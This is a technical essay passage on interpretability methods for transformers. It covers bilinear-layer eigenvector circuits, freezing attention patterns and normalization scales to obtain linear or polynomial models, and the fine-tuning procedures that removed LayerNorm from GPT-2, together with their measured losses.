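The resemblance to GPT-2 is loose. *FW Medium*, tdooms's model card for the 16-layer model, lists rotary position embeddings, whereas GPT-2 learns a vector for each position. GPT-2 medium also has 24 layers. Neither the appendix nor the card specifies the type of normalization, so LayerNorm is only a guess for the two larger models. Neither mentions any change to softmax.

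To get meaningful directions, Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the stream before the MLP and on the MLP's output. The directions in each autoencoder's dictionary are called features. For each output feature, the weights determine an interaction matrix that gives a coefficient for every pair of input features.

They applied this to what they call the not-good feature, in layer 4 of the six-layer model. It is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its largest coefficients pair a negation feature with a feature that promotes negative words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature interacts much with itself, so both have to be present to activate the not-good feature. So when the context points towards a negative word and the current word is "not", the layer promotes a positive word instead.

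The eigenvalues show the same logic in compact form. Two stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. With only these two, the output is

0.62(v·x)² − 0.66(w·x)²

where v and w are the matching unit eigenvectors. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that a sentiment feature has components (1, 1) along v and w and a negation feature has components (1, −1). Either one alone gives 0.62 − 0.66 = −0.04, which is almost nothing. Together they add up to (2, 0) and give 0.62 × 4 = 2.48. A difference of two squares thus acts as a logical AND.

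Pearce and colleagues checked the two-eigenvector formula against the feature's actual activation on text. The correlation was 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. They state that they cherry-picked this circuit.

### The low-rank test and its dependence on data

Pearce and colleagues ran a broader test on many output features from a layer about two thirds of the way through each of the three models. For each feature, they kept only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and compared the result with the true activation. With a single eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75.

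These are good results for one or two directions out of at least 512. But a correlation of 0.75 explains just 56 percent of the variance, and the test includes only inputs where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues report that correlations are generally lower for inactive features, which they attribute to noise. So the approximation predicts how strongly an active feature responds better than it predicts when the feature will be active.

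The result also depends on the autoencoder. In an appendix, Pearce and colleagues report training five autoencoders on the output of the same MLP in the 16-layer model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Since the MLP's weights did not change, low rank is partly a property of the chosen output directions. Reconstruction error, a standard measure of autoencoder quality, barely differed between good and bad choices of those directions.

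In the negation circuit, the interaction matrix, its eigenvalues and the coefficients between features come from the weights once the features are given. The features come from recorded activations, and Pearce and colleagues named them by looking at the text that activates each one most strongly. The correlations also required running the model.

One can choose output directions without data by flattening the layer's third-order tensor into a matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, and taking its singular value decomposition. This finds the output directions to which the layer's weights contribute most. Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this method only on a classifier of handwritten digits, where the leading direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line from digits with a strong horizontal one.

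### Why the results stop at one layer

Pearce and colleagues describe their circuits as "single-layer". Trying to trace the negation circuit back by one step shows why. Let r_j be the stream at position j before the attention layer and s_j its normalization scale. After attention, the component of the stream along the eigenvector v at position i is

v·r_i + Σ_h Σ_{j ≤ i} A^h_ij (vᵀ W_OV^h r_j)/s_j

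where h runs over the heads. The vector vᵀW_OV^h comes from the weights. It identifies what an earlier token must contain for head h to feed the eigenvector, for instance a trace of the word "sad". But the contribution also depends on A^h_ij, and the weights alone do not reveal whether the head gives "sad" 90 percent of its attention or 1 percent. The MLP then normalizes this sum and squares it, which produces products of attention weights for every pair of earlier tokens.

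Tracing the circuit forward leads to the same difficulty. Multiplying the not-good feature's output direction by the unembedding shows which words the feature promotes directly, up to the final normalization scale. But its effect through later attention layers depends on their attention patterns, and its effect through later MLPs depends on what else is in the residual stream.

The induction heads of Elhage and colleagues span two layers, but they are a favourable case because the first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token whatever the text contains, so its pattern is nearly known in advance. Other heads, such as one that attends to the subject of a sentence, have patterns that depend on the text. To analyse them, one has to run the model on a text and hold the resulting patterns fixed.

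Researchers have also built token-to-token tables for heads deep inside ordinary models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes several versions. The basic one multiplies a head's OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding, as if no other layer came before or after it. One variant first passes the embeddings through the model's first MLP, and another applies the final layer normalization to the head's output for each token. These corrections bring the tables closer to the real computation, but the model applies its final normalization to the whole residual stream, which includes more than one head's output.

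More recent work uses data to study weights across layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into many simple pieces, each the outer product of two vectors. They trained the pieces so that only a few are needed on any given input, and the output barely changes even when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. The method works on attention layers as well as MLPs, and many of the pieces span several heads. For example, one pair of query and key pieces detects "it" followed by a form of "to be".

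The pieces are parts of the actual weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues used them to edit the model's predictions about emotions by hand. But only one of their two measures of the interactions between query and key pieces is static. The other depends on data, and they trace connections across layers on particular inputs.

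## Freezing attention patterns and normalization scales

Running a model on a prompt produces a specific value for every attention weight and normalization scale. Freezing means storing these values and treating them as constants. This removes softmax and normalization, the only two operations that keep a bilinear transformer from being a polynomial.

In practice, one runs the model on a single prompt and saves the attention pattern of every head and the scale of every normalization. The saved numbers then replace softmax and the computed scales, while the weights stay as they were. A head now outputs

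Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j / s_j

where A_ij and s_j are fixed, so the head is linear in the token vectors. The QK matrices have dropped out, because all they did was produce A. A bilinear layer B reads x/s and outputs B(x)/s², which has degree 2 when s is fixed.

With attention patterns and normalization scales frozen, an attention-only model is linear in the token embeddings. In a bilinear transformer, the frozen attention layers don't raise the polynomial degree, and each MLP at most doubles it because it multiplies two linear functions of its input. After L blocks, the logits are therefore polynomials of degree at most 2^L in the prompt's token embeddings, the same bound as for L bilinear layers without attention or normalization.

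This polynomial gives exactly the model's logits on the stored prompt. It does not account for how the attention weights and normalization scales would change on another prompt, even one that differs by a single word.

### Multiplying out a small model

Take an attention-only model with two layers and one head in each, and absorb the stored scales into the attention weights. Write A and W for the pattern and OV matrix of the first-layer head, and A′ and W′ for those of the second-layer head. The first layer turns x_j into x_j + Σ_k A_jk W x_k. The second layer treats the result in the same way, which gives four terms at position i:

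x_i + Σ_j A_ij W x_j + Σ_j A′_ij W′ x_j + Σ_j Σ_k A′_ij A_jk W′W x_k

Each term is a path from the embeddings to the output. Elhage and colleagues call this method path expansion. The last term passes through both heads. Suppose the second-layer head at position 5 gives position 3 a weight of 0.8, and the first-layer head at position 3 gives position 2 a weight of 0.5. This path then adds 0.4 W′W x₂ at position 5, even if neither head attends from position 5 to position 2.

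With a bilinear MLP, paths multiply each other. Consider one block with one head, and follow a single coordinate of the stream, which is u at an earlier token and v at the current one. Suppose that the stored attention weights are 0.5 and 0.5, that the OV matrix doubles the coordinate, and that the stored scales are 1 before attention and 2 before the MLP. The head adds h = u + v, so the MLP reads (v + h)/2. If the MLP squares what it reads, it adds

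(v² + vh + hv + h²)/4

These are the four kinds of term in Sharkey's expansion of a one-layer model. Substituting for h and including the stream itself gives the complete polynomial:

u + 2v + v² + uv + u²/4

For u = 2 and v = 1, the polynomial equals 8. Running the block step by step also gives 8, since the head adds 3, which brings the stream to 4, and the MLP then adds (4/2)² = 4. For u = 4 the polynomial gives 15, but the real block would generally give a different value, because changing u also changes the scales and the attention weights.

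The full expansion soon becomes too long to write down. With 12 heads, the stream after one block is a sum of 182 terms: the embedding, 12 head terms and 169 MLP terms. In the second attention layer, each of these either stays where it is or passes through one of 12 heads, which makes 2,366 terms. The second MLP multiplies every pair of them, bringing the total to 5.6 million. So researchers usually compute only the sums they need, using a backward pass through the frozen model, and look at the largest contributions.

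### One prompt's constants or an average

One could average the scales over a large body of text and use that average for every token, instead of storing a separate scale for each token of a prompt. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) defines such a replacement for OpenAI's GPT-2 models, in which each LayerNorm divides by the average standard deviation of the tokens in a batch.

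An averaged scale is the same for every input, so it could support conclusions about all inputs, but using it changes the model. Baroni and colleagues report that replacing every LayerNorm in GPT-2 at once ruins the model irreparably, so they had to replace them one at a time while fine-tuning. An average also fits some tokens poorly. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position is nearly ten times as long as those at other positions.

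Attention patterns are even harder to average. An average would describe a previous-token head well, but an induction head attends to different positions in different texts, so its average pattern would be spread across many positions.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic freeze both attention patterns and normalization scales to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its output on one prompt. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already built linear graphs for individual inputs from similar parts.

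Ameisen and colleagues study models with ordinary MLPs, which stay nonlinear when attention and normalization are frozen. They therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Only about a hundred features are active on a typical token. A bilinear MLP would not need a substitute, because its coefficients are already exact. However, the connections in its graph would start from pairs of features.

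An 18-layer model that used the transcoder in place of its MLPs predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, without freezing anything. For the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales from one prompt and add back the transcoder's errors as constants. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt.

The computation between two features is now linear. The edge from one feature to another is the earlier feature's activation times a sum over all paths between them through attention heads and residual connections. Each path contributes a product of OV matrices and stored attention weights. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before its activation threshold applies.

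In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching letters. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

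Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the frozen model responds to changes as the original does, by making the same small change inside both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreement grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects could differ greatly. They suspect the frozen scales are responsible, since the original model divides a longer vector by a larger number and the frozen model does not.

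These tests cannot distinguish the error caused by freezing scales from the transcoder's own errors. They also do not measure the error from freezing attention, because the attention patterns were frozen in the original model too.

### A whole transformer as one linear operator

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the activation functions. For each hidden value z in an MLP, it stores the ratio φ(z)/z, where φ is the activation function. This ratio is Sharkey's modifier. Fixing these ratios makes even an ordinary MLP linear. Fixing the values of Lx would do the same for a bilinear layer.

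The whole transformer then becomes a single linear operator T that maps the token vectors to the output vectors. T has one entry for each pair of input and output coordinates. For 128 tokens with 768 dimensions each, as in the language model BERT-Base, T has about 9.7 billion entries. Atad and colleagues avoid computing all of them by restricting T to one output position. They then reduce the restricted operator to one importance score per input token.

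The TensorLens paper tested the scores by masking up to 30 percent of the input, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, and measuring how far the model's final vector moved. A larger movement means the scores identified more important tokens. On the image classifier DeiT-Base, the better version of TensorLens scored 0.82, while eight older ways of combining attention patterns all scored below 0.6. On BERT, tested with film reviews, it scored 0.158, while the older methods scored below 0.09.

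The results were less clear for models that predict the next token. On Pythia-1B, the best older method tied with TensorLens. On Phi-1.5, two simple averages of attention patterns scored 0.934 and 0.905, ahead of TensorLens at 0.892. Atad and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction depends mostly on nearby tokens, which makes this test less informative. Consistent with this, TensorLens clearly outperformed the older methods on Gemma 3, another next-token model, after it was fine-tuned for sentiment classification.

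The masking tests check a ranking of tokens, but not whether T predicts the model's output on a changed input. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on that error. If F is the real model, T comes from the input X, and ε is the change, then

‖T(X + ε) − F(X + ε)‖ ≤ ‖T‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

However, the last term is the error from predicting no change in the output. The bound is never smaller than this error, so it does not show that T is better than that trivial prediction.

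Atad and colleagues also tested T on new inputs. They averaged T over three prompts that express the same relation, such as the one between a profession and its workplace, and applied the average to new subjects. For most relations in Pythia-1B, the average reproduced the model's top answer more often than an established linear method did. For a relation between occupations and ages, both methods were close to chance. The averaging requires prompts of equal length, so it covers only a family of very similar inputs. Because of TensorLens's memory requirements, Atad and colleagues have tried it only on models with up to a billion parameters.

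### How wrong a stored scale can be

The clearest measurement of the error from freezing is for direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate how much a component, such as an attention head, contributes directly to a token's logit. The final residual stream r is the sum of all components' outputs. If one stores the normalization scale s of r, a head's output c contributes c/s to the normalized vector, and the unembedding maps c/s to a contribution to each logit. The contributions from all components, plus any constant terms, add up exactly to the model's logits.

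But a head's contribution in this sense can differ from its direct effect, which is the change in the logits when c is removed from the final stream and the result is normalized again. For example, suppose RMSNorm is applied to r = (3, 4), and c = (2, 0). The stored scale is 3.54, so the contribution attributed to c is 0.57 in the first entry of the normalized vector and 0 in the second. Removing c leaves (1, 4), whose scale is 2.92. The first entry of the normalized vector then falls by 0.51, and the second rises by 0.24 even though c's second entry is 0.

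If s′ is the scale without c, the direct effect minus the attribution is

(1/s − 1/s′)(r − c)

before the unembedding. The error is proportional to everything else in the stream, which is usually much larger than c. Looking at smaller components does not generally help, because the effect shrinks along with the error. For example, if c is a tenth of r, removing it does not change the normalized vector at all, but attribution credits it with a tenth of every logit.

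Baroni and colleagues measured this error in the logit of the correct next token for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average absolute error was 49 percent of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 66 percent. It was 58 percent in a copy with ordinary fine-tuning. It was zero in a copy fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, because a constant scale produces no such error.

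Some of this error may be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit does not change the model's predictions. The experiment did not separate these uniform shifts from errors that favour one token over another. But the experiment covers only the last of GPT-2 Small's 25 normalizations, and freezing the others too can add further errors.

Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges further away. Unlike a first-order Taylor approximation, however, a frozen model generally has the wrong slope at that point. If the vector entering RMSNorm grows by 1 percent, the real output stays the same, but the frozen output also grows by 1 percent. Frozen scales therefore give an exact breakdown of what happened on a prompt, but can mispredict the effects of even small changes to it.

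### What frozen attention leaves out

A frozen attention pattern shows where a head attended, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but doesn't show why any head attended there. Elhage and colleagues had already explained such attention in a two-layer model from the weights of its induction heads, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step back in this case.

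Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but does not show how the model picked out 1945. They report many cases in which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

For the same reason, a frozen model isn't guaranteed to match the original on new prompts. Suppose the text also mentions an Uncle Bob, and we change the last word from "Aunt" to "Uncle". An induction head would then attend to "Bob", but in the frozen model it still attends to "Sally".

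The usual reply is that researchers can study attention in two steps. Frozen patterns are enough to study what heads copy. Where heads attend depends on the attention scores. These are still polynomials before softmax, so researchers can analyse them separately.

### Explaining the attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this second step to attribution graphs. They use sparse autoencoders to write the stream at each position as a sum of features. Suppose the destination position has features f_p with activations a_p, and the source position has features g_q with activations b_q. Leaving out the constant factor 1/√d_k, the score is then

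Σ_p Σ_q a_p b_q (f_pᵀ W_QK g_q)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. If the model normalizes the stream first, Kamath and colleagues replace the normalization with a linear approximation, so their account of attention still involves an approximation of this kind.

They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to identify the scores that need explaining. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they place features at every layer and connect only adjacent layers. The drawback is that they no longer use the transcoders, and the connections through MLPs are no longer linear.

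In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carried "Sally" to the prediction seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles on the source side of the most important heads (between 3 and 10 percent of all heads). The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. How the model computed those features remained unclear, because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs that came from other tokens.

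Another, less expected example came from asking the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour word to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they did not. The model did not clearly recall the colour of bananas first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The eigenvalues of the QK matrices were mostly positive for the matching heads and mostly negative for the mismatch heads. These eigenvalues depend only on the weights, although Kamath and colleagues used prompts to find the heads.

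Other researchers have split up the scores in different ways:

- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) first trains a model to use fewer attention connections, then explains the remaining ones with pairs of features.
- Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, look for signals in a few dimensions of the stream that cause a head to attend to a particular token. Their method needs only one run of the model and no substitute for its MLPs.
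- Bushnaq and colleagues use pieces of the weight matrices instead of features. With them, they analysed how groups of heads attend to the previous token and how heads move information from the previous syntactic boundary.

The main gap is softmax, which makes the attention a token receives depend on the other tokens' scores as well as its own, so explaining one token's score only partly explains its attention. The method of Kamath and colleagues gives the scores at every position, but a person has to search through them to find out why a head didn't attend elsewhere. The number of feature pairs also grows with the square of the number of features. The explanations still start from a particular prompt, because the features active on it determine which pairs matter.

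## Removing layer normalization by fine-tuning

A stored normalization scale is correct only for the token it came from, and replacing every scale with an average ruins the model's performance. The remaining option is to change the weights until the averages work, which researchers do by training the model a little further (fine-tuning). If the model still performs well with constant scales, it no longer divides by anything that depends on the input, and the rest of normalization folds into the neighbouring matrices. The resulting model is slightly different from the original, but a description of it holds for every prompt.

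Almost all the evidence comes from GPT-2, whose MLPs use GELU. But no step of the procedure involves the activation function, so one could also try it on a bilinear transformer.

### The procedure

Replacing LayerNorm's scale σ with a constant σ̄ gives

g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + b

which is a linear map plus a constant. To get there:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on text like its training data, with every normalization still active.
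2. Choose one normalization and average its scale over many tokens. This average is σ̄.
3. From now on, divide by σ̄ at that point in the model. The loss jumps.
4. Fine-tune until the loss is back near its earlier value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no normalization computes a scale.
6. Fold everything that remains into the weights.

Suppose the tokens that reach a layer have scales of 3, 4 and 5, so that σ̄ is 4. With normalization, the layer receives vectors of size 1. With division by σ̄ instead, it receives vectors of size 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Fine-tuning has to make the layer work with this spread or make the scales more similar. It can also correct a poorly chosen σ̄, because σ̄ appears only in the ratio g/σ̄ and g remains trainable.

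Folding is easier than in a model with real normalization. A constant scale does not depend on the mean, so the mean subtraction can go into the layer that reads the stream, along with the gain and bias. If that layer multiplies by W and adds a bias β, it computes

W(g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + b) + β = W′x + (Wb + β)

W′ is W with each column multiplied by the matching entry of g, every entry divided by σ̄, and each row's mean then subtracted from that row.

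### The first demonstration

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) first showed that this works, using GPT-2 Small. Until then, the only available language models without normalization were tiny ones trained without it. Earlier work had given Heimersheim reason for optimism by finding that the normalization scales in GPT-2 vary little between inputs, apart from a few special tokens.

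Replacing all the scales at once failed. The loss either overflowed or stayed far above 20, and fine-tuning did not bring it back down. This is much worse than guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8.

The likely explanation is that normalizations correct for one another. If only one has a constant scale, the layer after it produces outputs of slightly the wrong size, but the next normalization rescales the stream before another layer uses it. If all 25 have constant scales, nothing corrects the sizes, and the errors grow from layer to layer. Baroni and colleagues, who later worked with larger models, also attribute breakdowns during removal to a mismatch between the constant and the actual scales.

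In early experiments described in the post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* (2024), Heimersheim removed the normalizations one by one. The loss typically jumped from 3.0 to 3.5, and sometimes to about 5, but usually returned to between 3.0 and 3.1 within 10 to 100 training steps. When a change was too large, the loss rose to around 8 and usually did not recover.

The order of removal matters somewhat. Starting with the final normalization, before the unembedding, made the loss very high, and it was still 3.138 after 400 more steps. Removing it last caused only a small jump. The order of the blocks made little difference to the final loss when Heimersheim tried several orders for the normalizations before the MLPs.

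### Separate treatment of queries, keys and values

A single normalization precedes each attention layer, and the queries, keys and values all use its output. Heimersheim split it into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, so that the two could be removed at different times. The value copy was much harder to remove, and removing it after the query-key copy made fine-tuning more stable.

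Heimersheim reports this as an observation. One plausible reason is that softmax limits the effect of wrongly scaled queries and keys. Scores that are too large or too small make attention too sharp or too diffuse, but the weights still sum to 1. Values don't pass through the softmax, so a value vector that is three times too long adds three times too much to the stream at every position that attends to it.

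### A separate constant for first tokens

The first token of a text needs its own constant because its vector is far longer than the others. Baroni and colleagues measured that one early attention layer in GPT-2 Medium increases this vector's length from about 500 to 3,600. Dividing the vector by a constant suited to ordinary tokens would give the next layer an input several times larger than any it received in training.

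Heimersheim therefore used 16 passages of text to compute two constants for each normalization, one from the first tokens and one from all the others. The marker that separates documents also tends to have a large scale, so Heimersheim used the first tokens' constant for it too, but only in the value copies. Without this exception, Heimersheim could not remove the value copies.

These exceptions must be removed before folding, because all positions share the same weight matrices, which cannot contain a different constant for the first position. Near the end of fine-tuning, Heimersheim switched the special tokens to the ordinary constant too. This last step is convenient but not necessary for a polynomial model, because a constant that depends only on a token's position leaves the model a polynomial, with different coefficients at that position.

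### Results for GPT-2 Small

The best run took 1,200 training steps of about 490,000 tokens each. Normalization stayed fully active for the first 200 steps. Heimersheim then removed the 12 normalizations before the MLPs, one every 20 steps, then the 12 query-key copies at the same rate, and then the 12 value copies, one every 30 steps. Heimersheim removed the final normalization at step 1,040, the exception for document markers at step 1,060, and the exception for first tokens at step 1,160. A typical run used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU.

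On OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, the resulting model had a loss of 3.000. Heimersheim also fine-tuned a control for the same number of steps with its normalization intact, and it reached 2.966. The control is a fairer comparison than the original GPT-2 Small, which had a higher loss of 3.095 because it was not fine-tuned on this dataset.

On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the model without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.900 and the control 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million would also raise the loss by about 0.05. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four continuations, the model without LayerNorm scored 29.5 percent and the control 30.0 percent. Both scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so we can learn little about either model from this test.

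Removing the normalizations too quickly led to a higher loss. One run removed all those inside the blocks at step 50, and its loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1. Another run spread the removals out so that no two happened at the same step. This avoided large spikes, but the final loss of 3.006 was no better than that of the best run.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so folding the last normalization's gain into the unembedding would also change the embedding. Heimersheim therefore left the gain as a separate linear layer. To let standard software run the model, Heimersheim also set the stabilising constant ε in each LayerNorm to 10¹² and multiplied the gain by 10⁶. The software still computes √(σ² + 10¹²), but the result is always almost exactly 10⁶.

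### Scaling up to 1.5 billion parameters

Baroni, Heimersheim and colleagues made two main changes to extend the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. The original version worked on Small and Medium, but the gradients exploded on Large and XL.

The first change was to how the constants were computed. Heimersheim computed them before fine-tuning began, but the scales drift as the weights change, so a constant can be out of date by the time it is used. Baroni and colleagues kept recomputing each average during fine-tuning and fixed it only when they removed the corresponding normalization. For Large and XL, where limited memory forced them to use small batches, they smoothed the average over many batches.

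They also added a second term to the training loss, which penalises differences in scale between tokens:

L_aux = λ · mean over all tokens t of (σ_t − σ̂)²

Here σ_t is the scale of token t at the final normalization, and σ̂ is the average scale of the ordinary tokens, which exclude first tokens and document markers. The penalty includes those special tokens, so it pulls their scales towards σ̂. If ordinary tokens have a scale of 4 and a first token has a scale of 40, that token's term in the penalty's average is (40 − 4)² = 1,296. The penalty is applied only at the final normalization because every token's residual stream passes through it. The weight λ was 0.1 for Small and Medium, 0.03 for Large and 0.01 for XL.

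With this penalty, one constant per normalization was enough. The separate constants for first tokens had become a problem in these experiments, because removing them at the end almost always caused a spike from which the model did not recover.

Baroni and colleagues removed the normalizations much faster but in the same order: those before the MLPs, then the query-key copies, the value copies and the final normalization. In GPT-2 Small, they removed one every two or three steps between steps 20 and 104, then continued training to step 300. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, removal ran from step 50 to step 722.

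The table compares their models without LayerNorm to controls fine-tuned for the same number of steps. The filtered Pile omits passages with tokens absent from OpenWebText, such as tabs.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | OpenWebText: control | OpenWebText: no LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: control | Filtered Pile: no LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
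| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, the gap is 0.067 for Small and between 0.014 and 0.025 for the others. On the filtered Pile, it is about 0.06 for Small and Medium and below 0.02 for Large and XL. Baroni and colleagues report larger gaps on the filtered Pile, from 0.025 to 0.096, because they compare with the best model of each size, which is always the original GPT-2 on that dataset. Part of these larger gaps comes from fine-tuning on OpenWebText, not from removing normalization. For GPT-2 Large, whose original loss was 2.435, fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.073 of the total gap of 0.081.

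The gap for GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText is twice the gap in Heimersheim's best run, which used four times as many steps. However, more training after the removal does not seem to help. When Baroni and colleagues continued fine-tuning, the gap to the control stayed roughly constant.

The results are less reassuring on the unfiltered Pile, where the gap to the control grows with model size, from 0.03 for Small to 0.08 for Medium and 0.13 for Large. For XL, the average loss without LayerNorm was 130 because of three of the 10,000 test passages. These contained characters such as tabs, which the fine-tuning data lacked, and the loss on a single token reached 5 million. XL's median token loss without LayerNorm was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

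Losses in the millions are possible only without the final normalization. A normalized vector has a fixed length before the gain and bias are applied, which limits the size of the logits the unembedding can produce. Without normalization, an unfamiliar token can produce an extremely long vector and therefore extremely large logits.

As models get larger, the data needed to remove normalization grows slowly and the compute grows faster. XL has 12 times as many parameters as Small but needed only 2.6 times as many tokens, about 410 million against 160 million. Fine-tuning took 26 GPU hours for XL and 1.5 for Small. Runs still failed, most often while the value copies were being removed, and the larger models required a lot of tuning. In some runs, the MLP normalizations or the query-key copies could be removed from all blocks at once, but the value copies always had to be removed one at a time.

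### Fading normalization out with a gate

Heimersheim had considered weakening each normalization gradually instead of switching it off, but barely explored the idea. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, developed it into a method called TaperNorm. For RMSNorm, each layer computes a mixture:

α · g ⊙ x/s + (1 − α) · c · g′ ⊙ x

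The first part is ordinary RMSNorm, where s is the token's own scale. The second part multiplies x by constants and does not depend on s. The gate α starts at 1 and falls smoothly to 0. Only the second part then remains, and it can be folded into the next matrix. All the normalization layers being removed share one gate, so there is no removal order to choose.

Kanavalau and colleagues choose the number c by least squares, so that the two parts agree as closely as possible when the fade begins. If all entries of the gain are equal, their formula reduces to the average of s divided by the average of s². For two tokens with scales 1 and 3, c is 4/10 = 0.4, whereas dividing by the average scale would mean multiplying by 0.5. The smaller value gives the tokens sizes of 0.4 and 1.2 instead of 0.5 and 1.5. This lowers the total squared error from 0.5 to 0.4, because a wrong constant causes a larger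 error in a longer vector. The copied gain g′ remains trainable, so it can make further corrections.

TaperNorm removes many normalizations together, but gradually. When Heimersheim removed many together abruptly, it ruined GPT-2. This suggests that the speed of the change matters more than how many layers change at once.

### Why TaperNorm keeps the final normalization

In their default version, Kanavalau and colleagues gradually remove every normalization inside the blocks but keep the one before the unembedding. They show that this final normalization has a separate role in training, holding the scale of the output steady.

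Suppose the model already ranks the correct token first. With two possible tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits lowers the loss to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. In general, if training scales all the logits z by a factor slightly above 1, the loss changes in proportion to

Σ_i p_i z_i − z_correct

where p_i is the probability the model gives to token i. The sum is an average of the logits, so it lies below z_correct whenever the correct token has the highest logit. The loss then always falls, and training keeps making the final vectors longer. Kanavalau and colleagues call this logit chasing. A final normalization prevents it, because lengthening the vector before normalization does not change the logits.

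They tested another version that also fades out the final normalization. To replace its effect on training, they penalised the squared difference between each token's scale and a fixed target, which they recorded before the fade began. The penalty of Baroni and colleagues only partly replaces this effect. It depends only on how the tokens' scales differ from one another, so it stays at zero if every scale doubles.

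Kanavalau and colleagues first used TaperNorm while training small models from scratch on children's stories. The models had 8 layers and between 1 and 30 million parameters. Fading out the internal normalizations raised the final loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent, and fading out the last one too raised it by 0.8 to 1.8 percent. In the largest model, the loss rose from 1.277 to 1.286 without the internal normalizations and to 1.287 without any. Removing the internal normalizations also made that model generate text up to 18 percent faster.

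They then fine-tuned the four GPT-2 models with nearly the same settings as Baroni and colleagues. With the final normalization kept, TaperNorm did better on OpenWebText for Small, Medium and Large, but slightly worse for XL (2.514 against 2.505). On the filtered Pile, it did better at every size. Keeping the final normalization gave TaperNorm a slight advantage in these comparisons.

The version with no normalization had losses on OpenWebText of 3.069 for Small, 2.772 for Medium, 2.623 for Large and 2.531 for XL. These are lower than the losses of Baroni and colleagues' models for Small and Large, and higher for Medium and XL. On the unfiltered Pile, its XL model had a loss of 2.65, which is 0.18 above the control but far below 130, so removing the final normalization does not necessarily cause such extreme failures on this dataset.

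For a polynomial model, keeping the last normalization costs little, because an RMSNorm in that place does not change which token ranks first.

### Removal from a model with sparsemax attention

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) removed normalization from a model the size of GPT-2 Small that also lacks softmax and GELU. The aim was to prove facts about the model's circuits with an automated solver. Its MLPs use LeakyReLU, which is linear on either side of zero. Its attention uses sparsemax, which replaces the scores with the closest set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, sparsemax gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, which suits a solver, but it is not a polynomial.

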